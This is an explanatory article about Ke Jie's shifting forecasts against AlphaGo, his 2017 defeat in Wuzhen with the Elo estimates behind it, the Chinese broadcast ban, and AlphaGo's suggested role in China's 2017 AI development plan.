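# Ke Jie's defeat by AlphaGo and how top experts misjudged the machine

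## March 2016: what Ke Jie predicted and why

Ke Jie, a Chinese professional Go player born in 1997, was first on the world rating list when the computer program AlphaGo reached the top of the game. AlphaGo was developed by DeepMind, a London company owned by Google. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul, and Ke, then 18, declared that AlphaGo could not beat him. In May 2017 a stronger version beat him 3–0 in Wuzhen, in eastern China. Other experts also misjudged the program, and most top players and some AI researchers had expected Lee to win easily. Ke's misjudgement is easier to examine than most because he repeatedly revised his forecast in public during the Seoul match and once expressed it as a number.

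### The game and its ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives a fixed number of points in compensation, which was 7.5 in the Seoul match. The half point rules out draws and makes very narrow results possible. Under Chinese rules, for example, if Black ends with 184 of the 361 crossings and White with 177, Black leads by seven points on the board but loses by half a point.

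Players of unequal strength can even out a game with handicap stones, which the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. The number of stones needed to make the game even measures the gap between the players. Before AlphaGo, the best programs had beaten 9-dan professionals, the highest grade, only with a head start of four or five stones.

The other measure is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the player's expected score per game is

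$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Go has no draws under these rules, so a player's expected score is their chance of winning. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 70 points gives 60%, and a lead of about 240 gives 80%.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search. The policy network suggested plausible moves. It first learned to imitate strong human players from about 30 million recorded moves, then improved by playing against copies of itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The search followed the suggested moves, evaluated the positions they led to, used the results to reassess earlier moves, and spent more time on the lines that looked good. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also describes rollouts, in which the program quickly plays a position to the end to see who wins.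 AlphaGo blended the two kinds of estimate, giving more weight to the value network in the opening and to rollouts near the end. The search maximised the probability of winning, regardless of margin, so AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points.

### What people expected before the match

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, and it came sooner than most people had expected. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, told Nature that players had expected computers to need "another 10 years or so", in an article that Scientific American republished as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian,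 2016) gives the usual estimates as 10 to 30 years.

The long-range forecast had failed before Lee sat down to play. Experts now made a narrower claim, that machines would certainly win in time but Lee was too strong for this one. Lee himself predicted on 22 February that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, reasoning that the October games showed a program slightly below his own level, as Youkyung Lee (2016) reported in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. He added that the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist behind the program that solved draughts, also predicted in March that Lee would win, but said AlphaGo might be strong enough to beat him within a year or two.

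Zhu (2016), in an article for the Chinese news site Phoenix on the day of game one, interviewed two AI researchers who also favoured Lee. Zhou Zhihua of Nanjing University expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1. He argued that none of the methods DeepMind had described was new and that self-play should eventually stop producing gains. Two children of amateur 1-dan strength who play only each other might reach 2 dan, he said, but ten million games a day would not take them to 4 or 5. William Wang of Carnegie Mellon University thought 4–1 to Lee was the most likely score unless AlphaGo had improved greatly in the previous few months, which it had.

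People who had heard more about AlphaGo than most players were less confident of a human win. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. After DeepMind explained the algorithm to him shortly before the match, Lee Sedol stopped expecting a clean sweep but still expected to win, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. Both moved in the right direction, though two people are a small sample.

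### Ke Jie's forecasts in order

Before game one, Ke expected Lee to win 5–0. He said so only on 10 March, the day after Lee lost that game, in remarks that SHINE, Shanghai Daily's website, published as *AlphaGo can't beat me, says Chinese Go grandmaster Ke Jie*. The admission was embarrassing, so there is little reason to doubt it.

AlphaGo won game one on 9 March, while Ke commentated live for a Chinese audience. The post that made him famous outside Go, on the Chinese social network Weibo, seems to date from just after the game. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, gives the wording as 就算AlphaGo战胜了李世石，但它赢不了我 ("even if AlphaGo has beaten Lee Sedol, it can't beat me").

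Ke probably made the post on 9 March, after Lee lost game one, though the sources disagree. Xinmin Weekly places it after that defeat, but a report by the state news agency Xinhua says Ke made the claim before the contest began. The report ran as China Daily's *Top Go player ponders AlphaGo matchup* (2016) and, in a fuller version, as SHINE's *Go champ primed for battle with computer*. The wording alone doesn't settle the date, because The China Project's *Go master defeated by Google software, mocked by silver spoon boy* (2017) translates the first half as "AlphaGo may defeat Lee", which could be a hypothetical. But by his own account Ke expected Lee to win every game, so he had no obvious reason to announce beforehand what would happen if Lee lost. The China Project also quotes a billionaire's son who taunted Ke in 2017 about his boasting "when Lee lost to AlphaGo", so at least one hostile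 reader remembered the same timing. Xinhua's earlier date still deserves some weight, because its report appeared within days and Xinmin Weekly's account a decade later.

On 10 March, Ke admitted that he had underestimated AlphaGo, said that he no longer felt the certainty he felt against human players, and put his chance of winning at 60%. This was a much weaker claim than "it can't beat me", since a player with a 60% chance per game should expect to lose two games in five. In the same interview, he said that at the pace AI was improving, it might beat every human player within a few years, or "even a few months later".

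Ke Jie gave conflicting answers that week about whether he wanted a match. He told SHINE that he would now like to try. SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016) reports that he declined, saying that AlphaGo was weaker than he was and might copy his style.

AlphaGo won game two on 10 March and game three on 12 March, which decided the match. After studying the first three games, Ke said AlphaGo had been perfect and that, under the same conditions, "it is highly likely that I can lose". The next day Lee won game four, and Ke reversed himself and said that if that was the program's true ability, it did not deserve to play him. AlphaGo won the last game on 15 March. Ke then told Xinhua he believed he could beat it, because machines "still have loopholes in certain calculations", but that his chances were shrinking as it taught itself.

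From 9 to 15 March, Ke was judging one fixed program, AlphaGo Lee. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had explained before the match that AlphaGo would not learn from the five games in Seoul because it needed thousands of games to improve. Yet Ke kept changing his mind. He first predicted that Lee Sedol would win every game, then gave himself a slight edge over AlphaGo, then thought he would probably lose to it, and finally became confident again.

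Other professionals also changed their minds. During game one, Myungwan Kim, a professional commentating online, judged Lee and AlphaGo almost equal, with AlphaGo perhaps slightly weaker. Jiang Zhujiu, a 9-dan player, told Phoenix after that game that AI was certain to beat humans sooner or later, but that he had not expected AlphaGo to win a game before the fifth because he assumed it would need time to learn. Qu Jian wrote in the newspaper Science and Technology Daily that the Go world had first firmly believed humans would not lose, then despaired at 0–3, when people said AlphaGo could give anyone in the world the first move, and regained hope after the last two games.

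By the end Ke was in a minority, though not alone. On the same newspaper page, Wang Jingyu's *围棋的美丽新世界* ("The Beautiful New World of Go", 2016) said that most leading Chinese and Korean players had accepted the computer's strength, and named Ke as the exception who still believed he could win. The Korean professional Kim Ji-seok thought AlphaGo could give him two handicap stones. But DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) reported that Lee, who had just lost 4–1, said humans "still have a good chance".

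### What the public numbers allowed

Before the match, Ke predicted that Lee would win 5–0. For that to be the most likely score, Lee would need at least a five in six chance of winning each game, or odds of 5 to 1. Ke had eight wins and two losses against Lee, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the Elo formula, odds multiply along a chain of opponents, so Ke's implied odds against AlphaGo were at least 20 to 1, a chance of about 95%. He expressed similar confidence to SHINE, saying he had no interest in an opponent he could beat 100 times out of 100. After one game, he lowered his estimate to 60%, a drastic correction in the right direction that cut his implied lead from about 520 Elo points to 70 in a day.

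Ke's 60% estimate also agreed with the public ratings, although he could not have taken it from them because AlphaGo joined the list only later in the match. AlphaGo entered in fourth place with 3,533 points after losing game four, and rose to second, behind Ke, after game five. A player needs about 3,603 points to have a 60% chance of beating an opponent with 3,533.

Lee's results suggest something similar. AlphaGo beat him in four games out of five, and Ke had beaten him in eight out of ten, so both had won 80% of their games against him. By that measure Ke and AlphaGo were equally strong, which would give Ke a 50% chance of winning, and it was not absurd for a proud 18-year-old to put it at 60%.

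Five games are weak evidence of a player's strength. A program as strong as Lee would win at least four of the five about 19% of the time. A program that beat Lee in 95 games out of 100 would still lose at least one game in about 23% of such matches. A 4–1 score is therefore compatible with the program being about as strong as Lee or far stronger, and the rating list was based on almost nothing else.

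DeepMind had much more, because it could play as many games as it liked between versions of the program. In October 2017, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* gave AlphaGo Lee a rating of 3,739, about 200 points above its first entry on the public list. Against that rating, Ke, at 3,603, would have had about a 31% chance of winning each game. His chance of winning a five-game match would have been 18%, compared with 68% against the program's first public rating. These figures are rough, since only a handful of games against humans link DeepMind's scale to the public one. They suggest that Ke would have been a clear underdog in March 2016, though with a good chance of taking a game. Ke never played that version, and eventually met the much stronger AlphaGo Master instead.

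### Why strong players misread the program

The best-documented cause is that the evidence was old. Until 9 March, the only AlphaGo games that outsiders had studied closely were the five against Fan Hui, played five months earlier. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol confident about upcoming match with AlphaGO* (2016) notes that professionals had been able to look at those games since January, and they found real errors in them. Lee said he judged the program by its October play, and William Wang reasoned in the same way. This was a sound judgment of the October version, but DeepMind later rated that version at 3,144, almost 600 points below the version that played in Seoul. By the Elo formula, the March version would have beaten it in about 97 games out of 100.

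Once the match began, players had new games to study but often misread them. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts saw several mistakes in game one that could have lost AlphaGo the game. In game two, move 167 looked like a blunder that gave Lee a chance to recover. The professional An Younggil later suggested that a slack-looking move like this might be a declaration of victory, because a program that is nearly certain to win will give up points to slightly raise its chance of winning. Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident from about the middle of that game, when the commentators could not tell who was ahead.

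Some of AlphaGo's bad-looking moves were real errors, however. In game four, Lee played an unexpected move in the centre, move 78 of the game, and AlphaGo answered it badly while still estimating its chance of winning at 70%. Several moves later its estimate collapsed, and it went on to play a run of plainly poor moves. Ke's remark about loopholes was a fair description of that game. Safe moves and real errors can look alike on the board, and experts watching the game could not see the program's win estimates. Professionals are on record as having mistaken safe moves for errors. The idea that Ke rated AlphaGo below himself for this reason is only an inference, but a natural one, since he had just spent game one explaining its moves to an audience.

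Ke may also have used Lee as a yardstick. He said that he was judging from AlphaGo's games with Lee, and SHINE printed his 8–2 record against Lee beside his forecast, but no source shows him basing the forecast on that record. If he did, AlphaGo's style of play would have misled him further. A close game between humans usually means that they are close in strength, but it is much weaker evidence of that when one player is a program that trades points for safety whenever it leads. A player used to beating Lee would see an opponent who seemed only a little better than Lee and conclude that he could beat it.

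Outsiders also had almost no way to see how fast AlphaGo was improving. Before the match was decided, Zhou pointed out that AlphaGo's makers could study Lee's latest games while Lee could not study AlphaGo's. He thought this made the machine look stronger than it was. Years earlier he had found a program called Shoutan hard to beat for a game or two, then learned its weaknesses and could give it nine stones. That was a reasonable lesson from older programs, but it didn't account for how much DeepMind was still improving AlphaGo. Chen and colleagues describe two rounds of development shortly before the Lee match in which tuning the search settings alone raised the new version's win rate against its untuned self from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. Those are gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. If they add up in full, the total is nearly three times the edge Ke claimed over AlphaGo, not counting gains from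 better networks and faster chips. The figures are probably generous, because gains against an earlier copy of the program may shrink against a human opponent. Nobody outside the company could have known of them in March 2016.

Ke had no access to any of this, but he guessed AlphaGo's pace of improvement better than its level. Lee and Schaeffer had both spoken of a year or two. Ke's "even a few months" was closer. By the first days of January 2017, less than ten months later, AlphaGo Master was beating the world's best players online, including Ke.

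## January to May 2017: sixty online games and the 3–0 defeat in Wuzhen

On 29 December 2016 an account called Magister began beating professionals on Tygem, an online Go server. It changed its name to Master the next day and moved to a second server, FoxGo, on 1 January. It played about ten games a day with so little rest that many players suspected it was a program. By 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none, against opponents including many of the world's best. Gu Li, a former world champion, offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to the first human who could beat it, and lost to it three times himself. After the 59th win, a message in the chat room named Aja Huang of DeepMind as the person behind the account. Hassabis confirmed on 4 January that the player was a new version of AlphaGo, now known as AlphaGo Master.

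Ke Jie lost three of the 60 games. On 30 December he lost one by 5.5 points and resigned another after 128 moves, and on 3 January he resigned the third after 178. Other opponents could only guess what they were playing, but according to the Wall Street Journal, Ke knew in advance that Master was AlphaGo. *Google's AlphaGo AI Runs the Table on Asia's Go Champs* (Morris, 2017) relays an account by another player, Ali Jabarin, who ran into Ke after a defeat and found him "a bit shocked" and repeating "it's too strong".

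Ke's public remarks that week are hard to reconcile. Quartz reported on 4 January that he still had "one last move" to defeat AlphaGo. But the next day the Wall Street Journal quoted him as saying that humans had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, only for computers to tell them they were completely wrong, and that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He also became more guarded about a rematch. Sixth Tone's *Ke Jie, Humanity’s Last Hope, Loses to AlphaGo by Half a Point* (2017) quotes him as doubting that he would "be able to win easily". That still understated the program's strength, since it had beaten him in all three of their games.

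### What Ke could still hope for

If a typical opponent had a 5% chance of winning each game, Master would still win all 60 about one time in 20. A chance much above 5% is therefore unlikely, but the true figure could have been much lower. A player with a 5% chance per game would have about a 14% chance of winning at least one game out of three, and less than a 1% chance of winning the match.

Gu Li gave Ke a 10% chance of winning even one game in Wuzhen, and Sixth Tone reported that some people found this generous. His guess was defensible given the online results alone.

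There were also some reasons to think Ke might do better than the online players had. He was stronger than most of them. All but one of the 60 games allowed only 20 or 30 seconds a move for most of the game, whereas each side would have three hours in Wuzhen. He had more than four months to study how Master played, and Lee Sedol had shown in 2016 that a single unexpected move could lead an earlier version into mistakes. But extra time also lets a program search more positions, and Master had won two of the online games even though the operator entered a move other than the one AlphaGo chose in each, as DeepMind disclosed on 20 January. Ke could reasonably hope for one good game, perhaps one win, but he had no good reason to expect to win the match.

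### Game one: half a point

In April, Ke agreed to play three games in May at the Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen. He would receive $1.5 million if he won the match and $300,000 if he lost. Chinese authorities barred live coverage of the match inside the country.

On 23 May Ke took Black and opened with AlphaGo's ideas. Each corner has a 3-3 point, on the third line from both edges. Human professionals rarely played there so early, because a stone on it takes the corner quickly but has little influence on the rest of the board. Ke put his second stone on one 3-3 point and his fourth on another, inside a corner that AlphaGo had already claimed. In *AlphaGo's next move*, Hassabis and Silver (2017) call this a departure from his usual style and describe the 3-3 point as one of the program's favoured positions. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional, said that Ke had taken these moves from the Master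 games, and that the invasion in the lower part of the board had been unheard of before those games.

AlphaGo won by half a point after 289 moves. One more point would have won Ke the game. Ke had 13 minutes left, and AlphaGo had used just under half of its three hours.

AlphaGo gave up points freely once it was ahead, so Ke's half-point loss in the first game was a poor guide to how far behind he was. Of Master's 60 online games, 45 ended in resignation and one on time. The other 14 went to a count, and Master never won by more than 7.5 points. Eight of those 14 games finished within 2.5 points, two of them at exactly half a point, and Master won all eight. If each of the eight had been a coin toss, the chance of winning them all would have been one in 256. In *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, Okun (2017) reports that professionals in Wuzhen also thought AlphaGo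 had let Ke close the gap.

Ke did not treat it as a near miss either. At the news conference after game one on 23 May, he said that AlphaGo had still played quite like a human the year before, but had now become "like a god of Go". The New York Times and Sixth Tone reported the remark that day. A Reuters report, published by Fortune as *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017), attributes nearly the same words to him after game two on 25 May, so he may have repeated the remark.

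### Games two and three: resignations

Ke played better on 25 May, this time with White. Hassabis said afterwards that, by AlphaGo's assessment, Ke had played the first 50 moves perfectly, and that for roughly the first 100 it was the closest game anyone had played against this version. Ke thought he had been very close to winning in the middle of the game and blamed his excitement for the bad moves that followed. "I could feel my heart thumping," he said, in an Associated Press report published by Macau Daily Times (2017). He lost ground in the lower part of the board, AlphaGo simplified the position, and he resigned at move 155.

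"Perfectly" presumably means that none of Ke's moves lowered his chance of winning in AlphaGo's own estimate, so it does not rule out mistakes that the program would also have missed. But Ke was probably right to feel that he was in the game. Uberdude (2018), in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a thread on a Go forum, notes that DeepMind's teaching tool for AlphaGo gives White about a 53% chance at the start. Ke, as White, therefore began very slightly ahead, and he kept that lead for 50 moves. However, estimates like this come from games the program plays against itself, so they apply only if both sides keep playing at its level. Ke was a much weaker player than AlphaGo, and would usually lose to it from an even position.

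After this game, the two sides agreed that Ke would play White again. On 26 May, a team of five top professionals also lost to AlphaGo. Ke started the final game badly the next day, never recovered, and resigned at move 209. He had about 32 minutes left, while AlphaGo had an hour and a half. The International Go Federation's *The Curtain comes down on Ke jie-AlphaGo Match* describes AlphaGo as in full control throughout and the last two games as clear evidence of a gap in strength.

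Ke made his best-known concessions on Saturday 27 May. In an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reported in Gong's *Ke Jie wants you to know weiqi is fun*, he called AlphaGo "just flawless, and merciless" and his own start "horrible". He said the gap between them was so large that "I can't catch it up in my lifetime". The South China Morning Post's *AlphaGo vanquishes world’s top Go player, marking AI’s superiority over human mind* quotes a variant, "perfect, flawless, without any emotions", and paraphrases him as conceding that he would never be able to beat AlphaGo in his lifetime. Either version completely reversed what he had posted 14 months earlier. He seemed to have that post in mind when he told CGTN that no smart person would "bluff on the Internet like me".

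### How large the gap was

In October 2017 DeepMind published a rating of 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. Ke's rating on the public list changed little over this period. *The Reign of Ke Jie*, a forum thread, has him at 3,634 at the end of 2016, his highest figure up to then. *New version of AlphaGo trained only by playing itself beats existing AlphaGo*, a forum post from October 2017, puts him at around 3,660, and Li, in *Chinese Go Grandmaster Ke Jie*, gives 3,621 at a later date. With 3,660, his expected score per game was

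$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(4858-3660)/400}} \approx \frac{1}{990}$$

The lowest of the three ratings gives Ke about a one in 1,240 chance of winning a game, so the choice of rating hardly matters. At roughly one in a thousand, he would have needed to play almost 700 games to have an even chance of winning at least one.

This figure is probably too pessimistic, though it is hard to say by how much. Most of the gap of about 1,200 points comes from comparing programs with each other. AlphaGo Lee's rating was 3,739, only 79 points above Ke's, and the other 1,119 points separate AlphaGo Lee from AlphaGo Master. Adding the two assumes that Master would beat a human of AlphaGo Lee's strength as reliably as it beats AlphaGo Lee, which may not be true. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, said in Wuzhen that Master had trained on games that its predecessors played against themselves. Such a program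 could become especially good at exploiting its predecessors' usual mistakes, which differ from a human's.

A gap of 1,200 points is also far outside the range where people normally use the formula. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) explains that the scale was built around the idea that a 200-point lead gives the stronger player about 75% of the score. Ke's games in 2016 fitted that range well, as his opponents had an average rating of about 3,430, some 200 points below his own. Every further 200 points multiplies the odds by about three, and a 1,200-point gap combines six such steps. Nobody had tested whether the steps still add up between a human and a program.

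The games against humans support a smaller claim. A 5% chance for the human, about the highest figure that fits 60 straight losses, corresponds to a lead of roughly 510 points over an average opponent. Since Ke was stronger than that average, his own deficit could have been smaller still. The real gap probably lay somewhere between a few hundred points and 1,200. Even near the bottom of that range Ke was a heavy underdog in every game, and would have had to be very lucky to win the match. (He himself had no great respect for the list. Li quotes him calling it "unreliable and pointless", although he was talking about its ranking of humans.)

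### What "three stones stronger" meant

On 24 May, between the first two games, Silver described AlphaGo's progress in terms of handicap stones. In DeepMind's tests, the version that beat Fan Hui could give four stones to the best earlier programs, AlphaGo Lee could give that version three, and AlphaGo Master could give AlphaGo Lee three. Silver said Master also used only a tenth of AlphaGo Lee's computation, so its extra strength had not come from more computing power.

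Silver warned that Master's three-stone advantage over AlphaGo Lee did not necessarily convert into human handicaps, so it did not follow that Master could give three stones to Lee Sedol or Ke. The Chinese portal Sina then ran DeepMind's explanation under a headline saying that AlphaGo had no such advantage over top humans. Okun reports one possible reason from professionals at the event. A program that receives three stones plays slackly because it is far ahead, which gives its opponent plenty of chances to catch up, whereas a human would try to hold on to the lead. AlphaGo Lee may therefore have been unusually bad at using a head start, which would make Master look better than it was.

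DeepMind's own ratings suggest that stones and Elo points do not convert at a fixed rate. AlphaGo Lee was three stones stronger than the version that beat Fan Hui, and its rating was 595 points higher. Master was also three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but its rating was 1,119 points higher, nearly twice the difference. Uberdude compares turning one measure into the other to "converting apples to volts". The three-stone result is good evidence that DeepMind had greatly improved the program in about a year. It does not show how many stones Ke would have needed for an even game, and nobody tested this in Wuzhen.

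### AlphaGo Zero and the retirement

By then DeepMind had developed a further version, AlphaGo Zero, which probably no one in the hall from outside the company knew about. Nature received DeepMind's paper on Zero on 7 April 2017, more than six weeks before game one. Earlier versions had all begun by learning from human games, but Zero started with random moves and improved only by playing itself. It used a single neural network to suggest moves and judge positions, with no rollouts.

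DeepMind made AlphaGo Zero public on 18 October. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, report that it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training and was stronger than Master after 40 days. The 40-day version beat Master 89–11 and was rated 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best humans. It had a larger network than the three-day version, which Uberdude rates at about 4,350, well below Master. The April submission date proves that AlphaGo Zero existed before the Wuzhen match. The version stronger than Master probably did too, but this is not certain, because authors can revise a paper while a journal reviews it.

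Zero's results also help make up for the small number of games at Wuzhen. A player exactly as strong as Ke would win 3–0 one time in eight, so Grace, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, does not take the match as proof that AlphaGo was the better player overall. She argues instead that if Master would have beaten Ke in more than 11% of games, Zero would beat him more than half the time. This still infers Zero's strength against Ke from Master's, but 11% is a low threshold, given that Master had won all six of its games against Ke.

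Hassabis and Silver announced on 27 May, the day of the last game, that the summit had been AlphaGo's final match event. They promised a teaching tool, on which Ke had agreed to collaborate, and one more academic paper later that year, but did not mention AlphaGo Zero by name. They also began releasing 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Ke looked at the first ten that day and told CGTN, "First impression: I don't understand it." The Chinese Weiqi Association, the country's governing body for Go, awarded AlphaGo a professional 9-dan title. AlphaGo Zero never played a public match against a professional, so its lead over the best humans remained an estimate.

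## The broadcast ban and China's turn to AI

Most people in China could not watch Ke lose. On 19 May 2017, four days before the first game, a live-streaming company in Shanghai learned that it could not broadcast the match and recalled the staff it had sent to Wuzhen. A video editor at the company described the order to Quartz. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that their organisations had received similar orders orally.

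China Digital Times, a website that collects censorship instructions, published a written version of the ban, which said that the match "may not be broadcast live in any form and without exception". It covered video, photographs, text commentary and "self-media" accounts, which are independent publishers on social media. According to The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark*, websites also had to withdraw any live stream they had already announced. The text's source is unknown, so it is weaker evidence than the journalists' accounts, but broadcasters acted as if it were genuine. The state sports channel CCTV5 cancelled its planned live coverage, and the South China Morning Post reported that the match was missing from popular streaming services such as Tencent and Sina.

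The instructions about Google seem to have varied. One of the three journalists said his publication could not mention the company at all, while another could name it but not write about its products. *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (Mcdonald, 2017) found that Chinese reports on game one were short and that none mentioned Google. However, an English-language report from Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, called AlphaGo Google's program in a photo caption. Gong's interview with Ke for CGTN four days later names neither Google nor DeepMind.

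The ban had many gaps. Bilibili and other sites copied each move onto their own boards during the game, without pictures from the hall. A recording of game one appeared on the video site Youku the following night, according to Macau Daily Times, and Ke posted about the event to some 3.5 million followers on Weibo. Determined fans could follow the moves, but to watch Ke play live they had to get around the block on YouTube, where Google streamed the games. Fans were still angry. One blogger could not understand "why a game held in China cannot be broadcast in China". Another, quoted in AFP's *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017), wrote: "I just lost my chance to witness such a historic moment."

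### Google or national pride

Chinese officials gave no reason for the ban. Censorship orders are officially secret, and the State Council Information Office did not answer Quartz's questions. Observers at the time suggested two explanations.

One explanation is Google's standing in China. The company opened a Chinese search site in 2006 and at first cooperated with censorship. In 2010, after hacking attacks that appeared to come from China, it refused to continue censoring results and closed the site, and the authorities have blocked most of its services since. By 2017 Google was trying to return. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had visited a leading Go academy in Beijing soon after the Lee Sedol match, according to Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017), and in March 2017 Google announced that its Translate app would work in China again.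 Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) describes the Wuzhen match as a major bridge-building exercise. The official stream clearly showed Google's logos, so live coverage would have given hours of publicity to a company whose main products the state blocked.

The other explanation is that the government feared a humiliating defeat in a game that China invented. The Irish Times article suggests it worried that a heavier loss than the half point of game one would hurt national pride. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military, wrote in *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) that the leadership might have found it awkward for a foreign program to beat China's best players, but that the ban could also have reflected how sensitive a subject Google was.

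Google also owned AlphaGo during the Lee Sedol match in 2016, which by Google's count 60 million people in China watched online. Comparing the two matches doesn't settle the reason for the ban, because in May 2017 the likely loser was Chinese and Google was running the event in China.

The orders about Google's name are better evidence, because an official who worried only about national pride would have had no reason to care whether a report mentioned Google. The authorities also let the media report Ke's losses, and a state broadcaster published his admission that he could not catch up with AlphaGo in his lifetime. Pride may still have played a part, because a short written report is easier to control than hours of live video of a distressed teenager. But Google's position explains more of what happened. It is unclear why the authorities let Google hold the event at all. The local sports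 authority co-hosted it, so perhaps sports officials and censors wanted different things.

### Which match was the "Sputnik moment"?

Many writers have described AlphaGo as China's Sputnik. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 alarmed the American public, and the US government responded by creating NASA and paying for more mathematics and science teaching. The comparison with AlphaGo spread in the days after 20 July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan.

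The New York Times had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. In Quartz's summary, they said that the Go defeats had played a role in the plan's ambitions. Other writers soon made the claim stronger. On 24 July, Clark (2017) wrote in the newsletter Import AI that "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment", linking to the Times. In early August, an article carried by CNAS (2017), the Center for a New American Security, reported the professors as saying that the games "galvanized the country's politicians". The professors are important witnesses, but they are only two anonymous advisers, and their description of the defeats as one factor is weak evidence that the defeats were the cause.

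Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, told the best-known version of the story in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He opens with Ke playing in Wuzhen and notes that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke resigned the final game. His evidence of a national reaction, however, comes from the Lee Sedol match, which he says drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and plunged China "into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. (Google's figure of 60 million covers only online viewers, which may explain some of the difference.) Kai-Fu Lee was well placed to see how investors reacted, but he also ran a fund that invested in Chinese technology and stood to gain from the excitement.

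Later accounts often mention Ke's defeat in Wuzhen but leave out the earlier match against Lee Sedol. The Star Tribune's review of the book dates the Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017, the day of Ke's final game. Newsweek (2019) and South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* also credit Ke's defeat. The Council on Foreign Relations and Kania (2018), in *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, instead place the moment at the Lee Sedol match. Kania is more careful than most, writing that the match appears to have catalysed the decision to develop the plan "in part".

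The choice of match matters because Sputnik affected the public as well as politicians. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher on Chinese AI at Oxford, called the Lee Sedol match a watershed "because it was broadcast all throughout China", in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019). The authorities had prevented Ke's match from being broadcast that way. It could still have impressed policymakers, and some officials watched game one in the hall.

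### What the military took from AlphaGo

The best-documented official reaction came from the armed forces, also after the Lee Sedol match. On 2 April 2016, 18 days after the last game in Seoul, the journal China Military Science published a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Kania lists participants from two military universities and the Academy of Military Science, which directly advises China's top military body.

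According to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), these strategists saw that commanding an army and playing Go both require long-range planning against an opponent, and one commentary likened the board to a battlefield. They concluded from the result that AI might play a large part in wartime decisions. Kania writes that the military's thinking about AI had been "deeply informed not by war but rather by a game".

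The workshop is much better evidence than anonymous recollections, because the military published a record of it within weeks, long before anyone called AlphaGo a Sputnik moment for China. It is evidence that the military paid attention to AlphaGo, but it does not connect AlphaGo to any budget or programme. The same report by Kania also traces the military's ideas to its close study of American defence projects, which had already made AI and robotics a priority.

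### The order of events

Most of the steps towards the July 2017 plan are easy to date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | The government releases Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covers robotics, intelligent manufacturing and self-driving vehicles |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | The "Internet Plus" AI action plan sets goals for a Chinese AI industry by 2018 |
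| August 2016 | A five-year science plan makes big data and robotics national megaprojects and supports AI without giving it a megaproject of its own |
| Late 2016 | The US government publishes three reports on AI |
| Early 2017 | The science ministry adds an "AI 2.0" megaproject |
| March 2017 | The premier's annual work report, which sets out the government's priorities, includes AI for the first time |
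| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the New Generation AI Development Plan |

China's interest in AI began before either match. Older state research programmes had supported the field, and the head of the search company Baidu was promoting a national "China Brain" project in 2015. Tse and Wang report that Chinese AI patent applications grew by 186% between 2010 and 2014, and that more than 40% of the world's top AI papers in 2015 had at least one Chinese author. Allen (2019), in *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, treats Made in China 2025, which appeared ten months before the Lee Sedol match, and the July 2017 plan as the two core documents of China's AI strategy.

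The May 2016 action plan came only two months after the Seoul match. Ministries rarely produce a national plan that quickly, so work on it probably began before the match, though AlphaGo's win may have helped it through. The August plan is more revealing because it still gave AI no megaproject of its own, five months after Lee Sedol's defeat, yet the government had added one by early 2017. Officials may have settled much of the August text before the match, in which case the delay reflects only the normal pace of planning. But the American reports and AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins also came between August and the decision to add the megaproject, and the timing alone doesn't show which of these events influenced it. The Wuzhen match can't have done so because it came later.

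The plan of July 2017 called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, note that drafting such a document takes real political capital and that several passages seem to be included only to satisfy different parts of the bureaucracy. Kania counts at least fifteen government bodies involved in carrying out the plan. It was published only 54 days after Ke's last game on 27 May, and negotiations on this scale could hardly have started after that game.

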